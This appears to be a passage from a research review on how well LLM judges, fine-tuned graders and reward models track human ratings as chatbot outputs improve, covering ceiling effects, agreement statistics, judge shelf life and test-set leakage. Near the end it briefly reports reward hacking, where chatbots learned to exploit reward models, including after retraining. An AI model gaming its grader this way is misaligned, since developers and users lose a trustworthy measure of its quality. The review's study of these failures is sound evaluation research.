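|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million) | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-large (355 million) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |

The two small trained graders did much worse on every set of LLM summaries than on summaries by BART, PEGASUS and T5. HHEM dropped 12 points on RAGTruth, even though its training data included other RAGTruth examples. But GPT-4o and o3-mini did slightly better on RAGTruth than on the older summaries. So newer summaries are not always harder for a strong LLM judge to grade, and a drop measured with graders from 2022 may not apply to current ones.

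In the original tests on *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), five existing graders had balanced accuracies of only 45% to 58%, but the benchmark's design makes low scores likely. *FaithBench* ran the graders on a large pool of LLM summaries and selected articles for which they disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When three graders flag a summary and two pass it, at least two of the five must be wrong. The selection also removed most of the obvious errors, which lowers the detection rate. The same thing happens when a newer system stops making obvious errors. Bao and colleagues warn that results on these difficult cases may not hold for all summaries.

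Even the FaithBench errors are easier to detect when judges see annotated examples. Tamber and colleagues gave each judge nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the errors. With these examples, o3-mini reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best result without them. This method requires people to annotate several summaries of every article used in the test.

### Errors without surface clues

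Comparing datasets by age does not show whether old errors are easier to detect because they are more conspicuous. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this more directly. They trained a small classifier to predict human verdicts from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They counted a summary as easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and as hard if it was confident and wrong.

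All six graders, including one based on GPT-4o-mini, did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. This supports the idea that graders detect errors more easily when the signs are obvious. However, the hard group probably also contains more mistaken human labels, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look wrong. Some of the graders' apparent failures there may therefore be the annotators' mistakes.

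Using problems with known answers avoids this issue. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. To keep problem difficulty constant, they calculated error-detection rates only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

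In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held across nearly all the judges and all three subjects, so it probably doesn't arise only from blind spots that a judge might share with a model from the same family. The judges accepted most correct solutions whichever model had written them, so their main failure with strong models was accepting wrong ones.

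Zhou and colleagues also used a separate LLM to look for surface errors such as self-contradictions, and found fewer in stronger models. In the cases they examined, strong models often made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, producing a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. This is the clearest evidence that a grader can be less sensitive to a better model's errors. However, it comes from problems with a single correct answer, which conversational prompts rarely have.

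### Mistakes in the human labels

Old summaries are still used as test data. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tests whether graders can locate unsupported passages, and 31% of its examples are XSum summaries by models that predate modern LLMs. Huang and Lane acknowledge that the errors in these summaries differ significantly from those of current models.

GPT-5-mini's F1 score for finding flawed sentences was 0.885 on the old summaries, 0.569 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.493 on FaithBench. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are flawed with the share of flawed sentences that the grader flags. Unlike balanced accuracy, it depends heavily on how common errors are, so the gap may not reflect the age of the summaries. Errors appear in 91% of the old summaries, and a grader that flagged every one of these short summaries would score about 0.9 or more. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse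 at marking the exact words at fault in the old summaries (0.514) than in RAGTruth's (0.541).

Incorrect labels complicate the comparison further. Across the whole collection, GPT-5-mini completely missed 2,524 of the passages that people had marked as errors. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these misses, and it attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators. That share is a rough estimate, because nobody checked GPT-5.4's decisions by hand.

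An old test set can therefore also understate how good a modern grader is. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had two people review cases from two older test sets, SummEval and QAGS-C, where GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original label did not all agree. With the revised labels, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose by 4.3 points on QAGS-C and an estimated 2.3 on SummEval. Gemini's rose by 8.5 and an estimated 3.8 points, respectively.

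The true gains may be smaller. The reviewers were two of the study's own researchers, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which could have persuaded them to side with the models. They also reviewed only disputed cases, so they could not find wrong labels that both models had accepted. For SummEval, they reviewed 100 of the 242 disputed summaries and assumed the rest would follow the same pattern.

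## What happens when almost every response is fluent and relevant

As chatbots improved, some faults became rare and harder to spot. When nearly every response gets the top score for fluency, the scores no longer show which chatbot writes better or whether a grader would notice a badly written response. This ceiling effect is an extreme form of range restriction, and it distorts each common measure of agreement differently.

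### Correlation, accuracy and kappa near the ceiling

If people call all 100 responses in a test set fluent, the correlation between their ratings and the grader's is undefined because their ratings don't vary. Accuracy, the share of responses on which the grader and people agree, still has a value, but a program that always answers "fluent" would score 100%. Balanced accuracy normally gives such a program a low score, but it can't be calculated here because the set has no flawed responses.

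Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of responses on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters each flag one response in 100 as disfluent, but not the same one. They agree on the other 98, so Pₒ is 0.98. By chance, both would answer "fluent" with probability 0.99 × 0.99 and "disfluent" with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so Pₑ is the sum, 0.9802. Kappa is −0.0002 / 0.0198, or about −0.01, which is slightly worse than chance.

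| Responses each rater flags | Responses both flag | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 50 | 49 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

The first and last rows differ only in whether the raters chose the same response. When almost every response is rated fluent and relevant, a single response can therefore move kappa across almost its whole useful range.

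Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared kappa with several alternatives. In one of their examples, two raters agree on 90% of cases and kappa is −0.05, but an index called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89. In the first row of the table above, AC1 would be 0.98. AC1 describes the raters' overall agreement better than kappa does, but it doesn't show whether they can recognize a disfluent response. Reporting agreement separately for each label makes this problem visible. In the first row, agreement is 99% for "fluent" and zero for "disfluent".

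Finding no flaws in a sample of responses doesn't prove that a chatbot never produces them. If 3% of its responses were flawed, a random sample of 100 would still contain no flawed ones about 5% of the time, so a flawless sample of that size rules out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 flawless responses. Both figures assume that the raters catch every flaw.

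### One hundred dialogues by GPT-3.5

Mendonça and colleagues found no fluency errors in their small trial, which used dialogues from SODA, a collection of 1.5 million synthetic conversations. Kim, Hessel and colleagues (*SODA*, 2022) created the collection by turning facts about everyday social life into short stories and having a version of GPT-3.5 write a conversation based on each story.

Three members of the researchers' laboratory, two of whom co-wrote the study, read the first 100 dialogues in SODA's test set. They judged whether each whole dialogue was fluent, coherent and consistent with common sense, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. By majority vote, they judged 12 of the dialogues incoherent.

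The researchers then tested two established grading methods, G-Eval and LLM-Eval, and a simple prompt containing the annotators' own guidelines.

| Grader | Fluency (accuracy) | Coherence (correlation) | Common sense (correlation) | Overall (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| LLM-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
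| LLM-Eval, GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Simple prompt, GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Simple prompt, GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Simple prompt, Llama 3 8B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Simple prompt, Llama 3 70B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The fluency column measures only false alarms, not whether the grader would catch a disfluent dialogue. A score of 0.97 means the grader flagged three dialogues that people considered fluent, and 1.00 means it flagged none.

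With the simple prompt, GPT-4 flagged six dialogues as incoherent, and two of them were. GPT-3.5 flagged only one, correctly. GPT-4 caught one more incoherent dialogue than GPT-3.5, but its four false alarms gave it the lower correlation. GPT-4's accuracy was 86%, while a program that called every dialogue coherent would have scored 88%. Balanced accuracy was 56% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-3.5, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

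Compared with human judgments, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 overstated the coherence of the chatbots' dialogues. People rated 88 of the 100 dialogues coherent, while GPT-4 rated 94 coherent and GPT-3.5 rated 99 coherent.

GPT-4 missed a contradiction in one dialogue, where a speaker plans to move back to their home country, then assures the other person that they won't be living in different countries. The annotators rated the dialogue 2 overall, and GPT-4 rated it 5. GPT-4 was sometimes stricter than the annotators. It marked down a dialogue about patenting a newly invented catalytic converter because such converters already exist, but the annotators had not treated that as a matter of common sense.

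The best overall correlation, 0.38, is far below the 0.71 that LLM-Eval achieved on FED conversations. Range restriction alone could explain this drop if human ratings were about 40% as spread out in SODA as in FED. The missed incoherent dialogues are better evidence of a weakness, but only 12 dialogues were incoherent, so GPT-4's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 48%.

### A comparison with chatbots from before 2022

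The same three researchers extended this work later in 2024 with *SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024). They first analysed the faults in 100 SODA dialogues and compared them with published results for four older chatbots (BlenderBot 2, a second BlenderBot variant, Emora and BART-FiD-RAG). Those results come from *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), in which students held 400 conversations with the chatbots and trained annotators labelled each response for 16 behaviours.

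| Fault | SODA (GPT-3.5) | Four older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 47% |
| Relevance | 0% | 48% |
| Common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Coherence | 14% | 15% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| Fluency | 0% | 1% |
| Other | 6% | 13% |

On these figures, relevance problems disappeared while contradictions remained almost as common as before. Fluency hardly changed, because annotators had found fewer than 1% of even the older chatbots' responses hard to understand.

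The fall in relevance problems is probably exaggerated. The 48% combines three labels: ignoring the user, saying something irrelevant and introducing a new topic. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* reported that about 10% of responses ignored the user and that 10% to 20% were irrelevant, depending on the chatbot. Together, these two faults affected at most about 30% of responses, so the rest of the 48% must have only introduced a new topic, which people often do in ordinary conversation.

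The way SODA was built also favours relevance. GPT-3.5 wrote both speakers' lines in a single pass, so it never had to respond to a real person who changed the subject or wrote something confusing. Kim and colleagues also discarded 31% of the original conversations, including repetitive or malformed dialogues and those that didn't reflect the fact they were based on. A chatbot talking to real people may therefore make more of these mistakes than SODA's filtered dialogues contain. GPT-3.5 is also outdated now, so the faults that remain in SODA may not be those of current models.

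### GPT-4's ratings and the human checks

The researchers next had GPT-4 evaluate responses in 10,000 SODA dialogues. They chose the longest dialogues because they expected them to contain more contradictions. The result, Soda-Eval, contains 122,648 rated responses, each with a list of faults, a score from 1 to 5 and a short explanation. GPT-4 found no fault in 74.6% of the responses and gave about 81% of them the top score, so a grader that always answered 5 would match GPT-4 about 81% of the time.

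Mendonça and colleagues checked GPT-4's work in two ways. First, three annotators reviewed its verdicts on each of 200 responses. On average, they accepted 86% of the verdicts, but kappa between annotators was only 0.36. Kappa was low partly because the annotators accepted most verdicts. If two annotators each accept 86% of verdicts, they can agree on about 85% of cases and still have a kappa of 0.36.

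The 86% doesn't apply directly to the full dataset, because GPT-4's accuracy varied by type of verdict and it had found no fault in only 30.5% of the sample, compared with 74.6% overall. By majority vote, annotators accepted 77% of its coherence findings, 73% of its common-sense findings and 61% of its repetition findings. They accepted 92% of its "no fault" verdicts, so it had missed something in about 8% of those responses. At that rate, which is based on only five misses, it would have missed faults in about 6% of all responses, almost as many as the roughly 7% in which it reported a coherence problem.

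For the second check, five annotators rated 100 responses on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.73 with their combined ratings. The annotators then saw the faults GPT-4 had listed, though not its scores, and could change their ratings. The correlation rose to 0.82. The 0.82 figure is weaker evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, because the faults it listed had influenced the ratings. The annotators may have noticed real faults they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to GPT-4.

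### Why GPT-4's correlation was 0.38 in one study and 0.73 in the other

Both studies used the same version of GPT-4, dialogues from the same collection and annotators from the same laboratory. With 100 cases in each study, the margin of error runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for the first correlation and from 0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the studies also differed in several other ways.

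| | First study | Soda-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Text to be scored | Whole dialogue | One response, with the dialogue before it |
| Instructions to GPT-4 | Score each aspect | List any faults, then give a score |
| Sample | First 100 dialogues in the test set | 100 responses from the longest dialogues |
| Human raters | 3 | 5 |
| Correlation with people | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Scoring a whole dialogue may be harder, because many sound responses can hide one contradiction. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) ran into this problem with GPT-3.5, which often considered only some of the chatbot's responses when asked to label every one in a conversation at once. So they gave it one response at a time, along with the preceding conversation.

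The prompt may also matter, since the one in Soda-Eval included examples and had GPT-4 look for faults before scoring. But in the first study, GPT-4's overall correlation was 0.38 whichever of the three prompts was used, so small changes in wording seem to make little difference.

A wider spread of quality could also have raised the second correlation. For that to explain the whole gap, human ratings would have to be about 2.6 times as spread out in the second sample as in the first, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Averaging five raters instead of three also raises the correlation, because it removes more of the noise in human ratings. To separate these causes, researchers would have to get the same people and the same grader to score a single set of dialogues both ways.

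These studies don't consistently show graders doing worse on newer text. On whole conversations, the correlation was 0.71 on the old FED data and 0.38 on SODA, as critics of the old sets would expect. But on single responses, Mendonça and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people was higher on SODA (0.73) than on the old sets (0.59 on FED and 0.41 on part of DSTC10). This doesn't prove that newer responses are easier to grade, because the old sets had different raters and GPT-4 Turbo had a much shorter prompt for them.

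### How averages hide the remaining faults

Developers often combine several quality aspects into one score. If some aspects are at the ceiling, they raise the average without adding information about what still goes wrong. The fault rates from the comparison with older chatbots give very different pictures depending on how they are combined:

| Summary | Four older chatbots | SODA |
|---|---|---|
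| Average share without a fault: fluency, relevance, coherence and common sense | 77.0% | 93.5% |
| Average share without a fault: coherence and common sense | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Share without a coherence fault | 85% | 86% |
| Share without any fault | 47% | 71% |

The four-aspect average rises by 16.5 points, 12 of which come from relevance. The 93.5% figure alone does not show that nearly three in ten responses had some fault, or that contradictions were about as common as before.

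Averaging also makes later progress look smaller. If a new model halved SODA's coherence faults from 14% to 7%, the two-aspect average would rise by 3.5 points but the four-aspect average by only 1.75. The four-aspect average inflates chatbots' scores, but their ranking would stay the same as long as they all had perfect scores for fluency and relevance.

Averages can overstate a grader's ability in the same way. In the first SODA study, GPT-4 with the simple prompt was 99% accurate on fluency and 86% accurate on coherence, an average of 92.5%. A program that approved every dialogue would average 94% without detecting any flawed ones.

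Averaging scores across a conversation has a similar effect. If 11 responses score 5 and one serious contradiction scores 2, the average is 4.75. Mendonça and colleagues consider the lowest score more representative, because a conversation with a serious error shouldn't count as good. When they scored Soda-Eval's dialogues this way, most dialogues got a 2, even though most individual responses had a 5.

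Using the lowest score has the opposite weakness, because one false alarm can give a good conversation a low score. If a grader wrongly gives a low score to 3% of sound responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will mark down about 31% of flawless 12-response conversations. Reporting how many conversations contain each kind of fault avoids hiding the faults in an average, but false alarms still affect the counts.

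### Whether to drop fluency and relevance

Mendonça and colleagues advise rating coherence and common sense instead of fluency and relevance. That makes sense for comparing strong chatbots in English on a small sample, but it is less convincing as a general rule. *MEDAL*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), found that both fluency and relevance are still problems in some languages and for smaller models.

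A rare fault can also distinguish chatbots if the sample is large enough. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, fewer than 1% of responses were hard to understand, but the rate differed significantly in three of the six possible pairs of chatbots. Irrelevant responses were much more common, but their rate differed significantly in only two pairs. Whether a fault distinguishes chatbots depends on how much its rate differs between them and how many responses people label.

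An aspect with a low fault rate can still matter to users. The same study tested how well each label predicted the overall ratings of people who had talked to the chatbots. Relevance was among the better predictors, along with emotional understanding, consistency and common sense. Factual errors separated all six pairs of chatbots, but the labels for use of knowledge, including factual errors, generally predicted overall quality poorly. An aspect can therefore distinguish chatbots well without mattering much to their users, or the reverse.

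Fluency and relevance are still useful as basic checks, reported separately from the average. A developer could stop paying people to rate the fluency of every English response but still test fluency after changing the model or adding a language. The old test sets are useful for testing whether a grader can detect disfluent responses, because they contain plenty of them. Their age is less of a problem for this purpose, though a grader that detects a 2020 chatbot's garbled text might still miss subtler errors in a newer chatbot's responses.

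### The aspects that benchmarks use now

Researchers have moved towards looking for more specific faults, but they haven't settled on a standard list. Finch and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 could detect nine behaviours, including self-contradiction, contradicting the user, factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy, in 1,634 responses from the older chatbots in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. They calculated F1 separately for responses with and without each behaviour, to avoid hiding poor results on rare faults. GPT-3.5 often did better than specialized classifiers but not as well as people.

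Recent benchmarks often choose aspects to suit a particular use:

| Benchmark | Setting | Aspects include |
|---|---|---|
| *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis* (2025) | Open-ended questions | Fluency, truthfulness, helpfulness |
| *From What to Respond to When to Respond* (2025) | Casual conversation | Naturalness, coherence, timing of replies |
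| *CompliBench* (2026) | Conversations governed by set guidelines | Following the guidelines throughout |
| *T1-Bench* (2026) | Agents that use tools for users | Helpfulness, coherence |
| *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) | Coding agents | Naturalness, coherence |

Three of the five include coherence, as Mendonça and colleagues had recommended. One still includes fluency, and two others include naturalness, a broader quality. Helpfulness and compliance with guidelines reflect the growing use of chatbots to complete tasks.

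Coherence is still hard to judge. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* compared its LLM judge with human ratings of 360 dialogues on a three-point scale. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalizes larger disagreements more, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to the difficulty of following the logic of an entire dialogue. That difficulty may also have contributed to GPT-4's poor results on whole SODA dialogues.

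Another option is to have a judge choose the better of two conversations, even if both would get the top score. *RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of multi-turn conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. Their Elo ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1,959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test therefore separates judges widely, but a preference between two conversations doesn't show how good either one is.

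Choosing harder aspects won't prevent a ceiling effect if the judge's scores are too high. In *From What to Respond to When to Respond*, GPT-4o gave the systems an average coherence score of 3.99, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same systems 3.36. Across all aspects, GPT-4o's scores were about 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, but the two judges ranked the systems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.88.

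## Graders that learned from older models' responses

Most of the LLM judges described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers also train smaller models as judges, using examples of responses labeled with the correct verdicts. These examples can become outdated, just as a test set can. If both the training examples and the test set come from old chatbots, a judge may do well on the test but badly on the newer responses that developers need it to grade.

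*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from either weaker, mostly older models or stronger, mostly newer ones, then tested each judge on both kinds of answers.

### Old and new answers to the same questions

The main dataset, DeepScaleR, contains about 40,000 Olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Nine models wrote 20 answers to each problem. The four weaker models, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, were right 17% to 26% of the time. The five stronger ones, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, were right 42% to 50% of the time.

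Singh and colleagues paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model and asked the judge to pick the better one. They showed each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the judge chose the right answer both times, so random guessing would score about 25%.

This design avoids several problems that affected the comparisons of old and new summaries. The two test sets use the same questions, and an answer key replaces human raters, whose standards might differ. Every pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have fewer errors to find in newer models' answers, and range restriction in the ratings can't explain a lower score. Because both answers in a pair come from the same model, the judge can't succeed by recognizing a better model's style. The researchers also excluded answers written by the judge's own underlying model.

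The design doesn't separate age from strength, since most of the stronger models are larger as well as newer. All nine models came out within about a year of one another, a much smaller gap than between 2020 chatbots and current ones. The results also apply mainly to questions of medium difficulty, because a pair requires a model to get the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others.

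### Four measures of a judge's shelf life

These are the accuracies of a judge built on Ministral 8B, a small open model, on questions that were not in its training data:

| Judge's training data | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models' answers | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Stronger models' answers | 58.82% | 60.86% |

Let J_weak and J_strong be the judges in the first and second rows, and let Acc_weak and Acc_strong be accuracy on each kind of answer. Singh and colleagues define four measures, each the difference between two of these accuracies:

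| Measure | Formula | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof: how the old judge's accuracy changes on newer answers | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 53.26 − 56.72 = −3.46 |
| RefreshAdvantage: what retraining gains on newer answers | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | 60.86 − 53.26 = +7.60 |
| BackCompatibility: what retraining gains or loses on older answers | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 58.82 − 56.72 = +2.10 |
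| CompatibilityShift: how the retrained judge's accuracy changes on older answers | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | 58.82 − 60.86 = −2.04 |

A developer who tested the first judge only on older answers would overstate its accuracy on newer ones by about 3.5 points.

### Results for nine judges

The researchers trained three models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate GPT-4o's correct explanations and verdicts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to prefer GPT-4o's correct verdicts to its incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. The table shows the results in percentage points, calculated from the study's accuracies on new questions.

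| Judge | Training | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | Both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
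| Mistral Small 24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 3.6 points on average. Six judges trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, also did worse, but their accuracy fell by less than two points.

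Each test set has 2,500 pairs, so the difference between two sets has a margin of error of almost three points. Some of the smaller drops could therefore be due to chance, including any single drop on MMLU-Pro. All 15 judges did worse, which is stronger evidence, although their results are not fully independent because many of them were tested on the same questions.

Retraining on stronger models' answers helped every judge, by up to 7.6 points. According to the study's text, Mistral Small 24B with DPO gained the most, and larger judges benefit more. In the table of raw accuracies, however, the largest gain is for Ministral 8B, and there is no clear pattern by size. Retraining lowered accuracy on older answers by only 1.1 points on average, so a developer could usually replace the old judge without losing much accuracy on older systems.

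### Mismatched training or easier answers

Eight of the nine judges trained on stronger models' answers did better on stronger models' answers than on weaker models' answers. If weaker models' answers were simply easier to judge, every judge would have done better on them, so the match between training and test data matters.

On average, judges trained on weaker models' answers scored 3.6 points lower on stronger models' answers than on weaker models' answers, while judges trained on stronger models' answers scored 1.6 points higher on the stronger ones. If a mismatch between training and test answers lowers scores equally in both directions, it accounts for roughly 2.6 points of the 3.6-point drop. The remaining point suggests that stronger models' answers are also slightly harder to judge.

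The three models' results before judge training suggest a larger difference in difficulty between weaker and stronger models' answers. With only a prompt, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the stronger models' answers. Their accuracy was only 28% to 41%, not far above guessing, so these gaps aren't directly comparable with those of trained judges. Still, testing the prompted judges on weaker models' answers would have overstated their accuracy on stronger models' answers by about as much as it did for judges trained on weaker models' answers.

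The judge has to choose one answer from each pair, so its errors don't show whether it would overrate a chatbot when scoring one response at a time.

### Updating an old judge

Because retraining from scratch takes time and computing power, Singh and colleagues also tried updating the DPO judges that had been trained on weaker models' answers. They trained these judges for about 1,000 more steps on stronger models' answers, compared with about 2,800 steps for full training.

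| Judge | Accuracy on stronger models' answers before update | After update | Trained from scratch on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

On new questions, the accuracies above show that updating closed almost half of the gap to retraining from scratch for Llama, about a sixth for Mistral Small and none for Ministral. On questions that the judges had seen in training, it closed between a third and a half of the gap for all three. The study reports that updating removed nearly all the advantage of retraining for the two Mistral models, but the accuracies on new questions don't support that.

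### Reward models in open conversation

The shelf-life study covers only questions with checkable answers. Evidence from open conversation comes from Meta, which trains reward models for its social chatbots. A reward model is a grader that scores a chatbot's responses during training, so that the chatbot learns to produce responses people prefer.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on successive batches of human preferences from late 2024 and tested each model on every batch. The table shows how often each model picked the response that annotators preferred after reading an existing conversation. Guessing would give 50%.

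| Latest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy was 72% to 75% on batches included in training, but only 56% to 62% on later ones. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, accuracy was 61% to 67% on batches included in training and 50% to 55% on later ones, which is close to guessing.

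These gaps are much larger than those in the shelf-life study, but the age of the responses may explain little of them. The September model did about as well on the December batch as on the October one, but its accuracy should have kept falling if the chatbots were steadily improving. Each batch may also have its own characters, conversation topics and annotators, which a model could learn about only by training on that batch. A change of instructions is a less likely cause, because Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines largely the same.

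In another case at Meta, a grader overrated a new chatbot. On user traffic, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But in a seven-day test with real users, the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to training that pushed the chatbot towards responses the reward model scored highly but couldn't judge reliably. Engagement isn't the same as quality, but the case shows that a grader can overrate a new chatbot because developers trained the chatbot to score well with it.

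Retraining may not fix this problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the faults a chatbot had learned to exploit. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on the test set, and the chatbot still found ways to exploit it, most of them new.

Retraining a grader also requires labels from a source other than the grader itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tested image generators that grade their own output. As training changed the generator, the fixed grader's correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. The researchers then retrained the grader several times on new images, using its own labels. The first retraining brought its correlation with the panel back up to 0.50, but the fourth brought it only to 0.19.

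### Stronger judges that use only a prompt

Judges that rely on a prompt have no grading examples in their training to become outdated, but newer responses can still be harder for them to grade. Zhou and colleagues found that judges missed more of the errors in stronger models' solutions. The pattern also held for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, for Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge, and for different prompts. When the solutions came from strong models, using GPT-4o as the judge brought little more benefit than using the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

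GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show how large the effect is for current judges. The earlier evidence from summaries was mixed.

Prompted judges can also become less reliable when the source of the text changes. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) had LLM judges decide which of two research ideas was more novel. Plausible prompt changes could shift their accuracy by more than 50 points, and large shifts were far more common when the comparison included LLM-generated ideas than when people had written all of them. The judge that seemed most robust on human-written ideas was not always the most robust once generated ideas were included. The study compares human and machine writing rather than old and new models, but developers face a similar risk when they choose a judge using one kind of text and apply it to another.

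### Published ratings in a judge's training data

A judge may also do well on an old test set because its training data included the human ratings. LLMs learn from large amounts of web text, and the ratings in USR and FED have been public since 2020. If a judge has memorized them, its correlation with human ratings will be too high on those responses but not on new ones. Dietz and colleagues list leaked test sets and outdated systems as separate problems, and a leak could inflate a judge's score even if old and new responses were equally hard to grade.

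*Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) shows how large the effect might be. GPT-4 read film plots, tried to name each film and predicted its IMDb score. The researchers then disguised the plots by changing names and summarizing the text.

| Version of the plot | Films GPT-4 recognized | Correlation, recognized films | Correlation, other films |
|---|---|---|---|
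| Original | 84.5% | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Names changed | 57.5% | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Summarized | 27.0% | 0.62 | 0.23 |

GPT-4's predictions were much closer to the real scores when it recognized the film. Recognizable films are probably better known and may differ more in quality, which may explain some of the difference. Film scores are much more widely published than ratings of chatbot responses, so the effect on a dialogue test set could be smaller.

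A judge can score higher on questions from its training data even if it hasn't seen the ratings. In the shelf-life study, the Mistral Small judge trained with both methods on stronger models' answers scored 81.3% on questions from its training data and 71.1% on new questions, although the answers were new in both cases. That ten-point gap is larger than any drop caused by switching from weaker to stronger models' answers.

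Overlap between training and test data doesn't always raise scores, however. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a reward model whose training data included about 5,400 prompts that may have overlapped with RewardBench, a test set for reward models. When the model's developers removed most of these prompts and retrained it, its scores rose. Overlap is therefore a reason to investigate a grader's score, but doesn't prove that the score is too high.

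To look for leaks, researchers can show a model a few test examples and see whether it continues with others from the same set. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, reproduced other test examples with their answers. The study then recalculated benchmark scores with every leaked example marked wrong.

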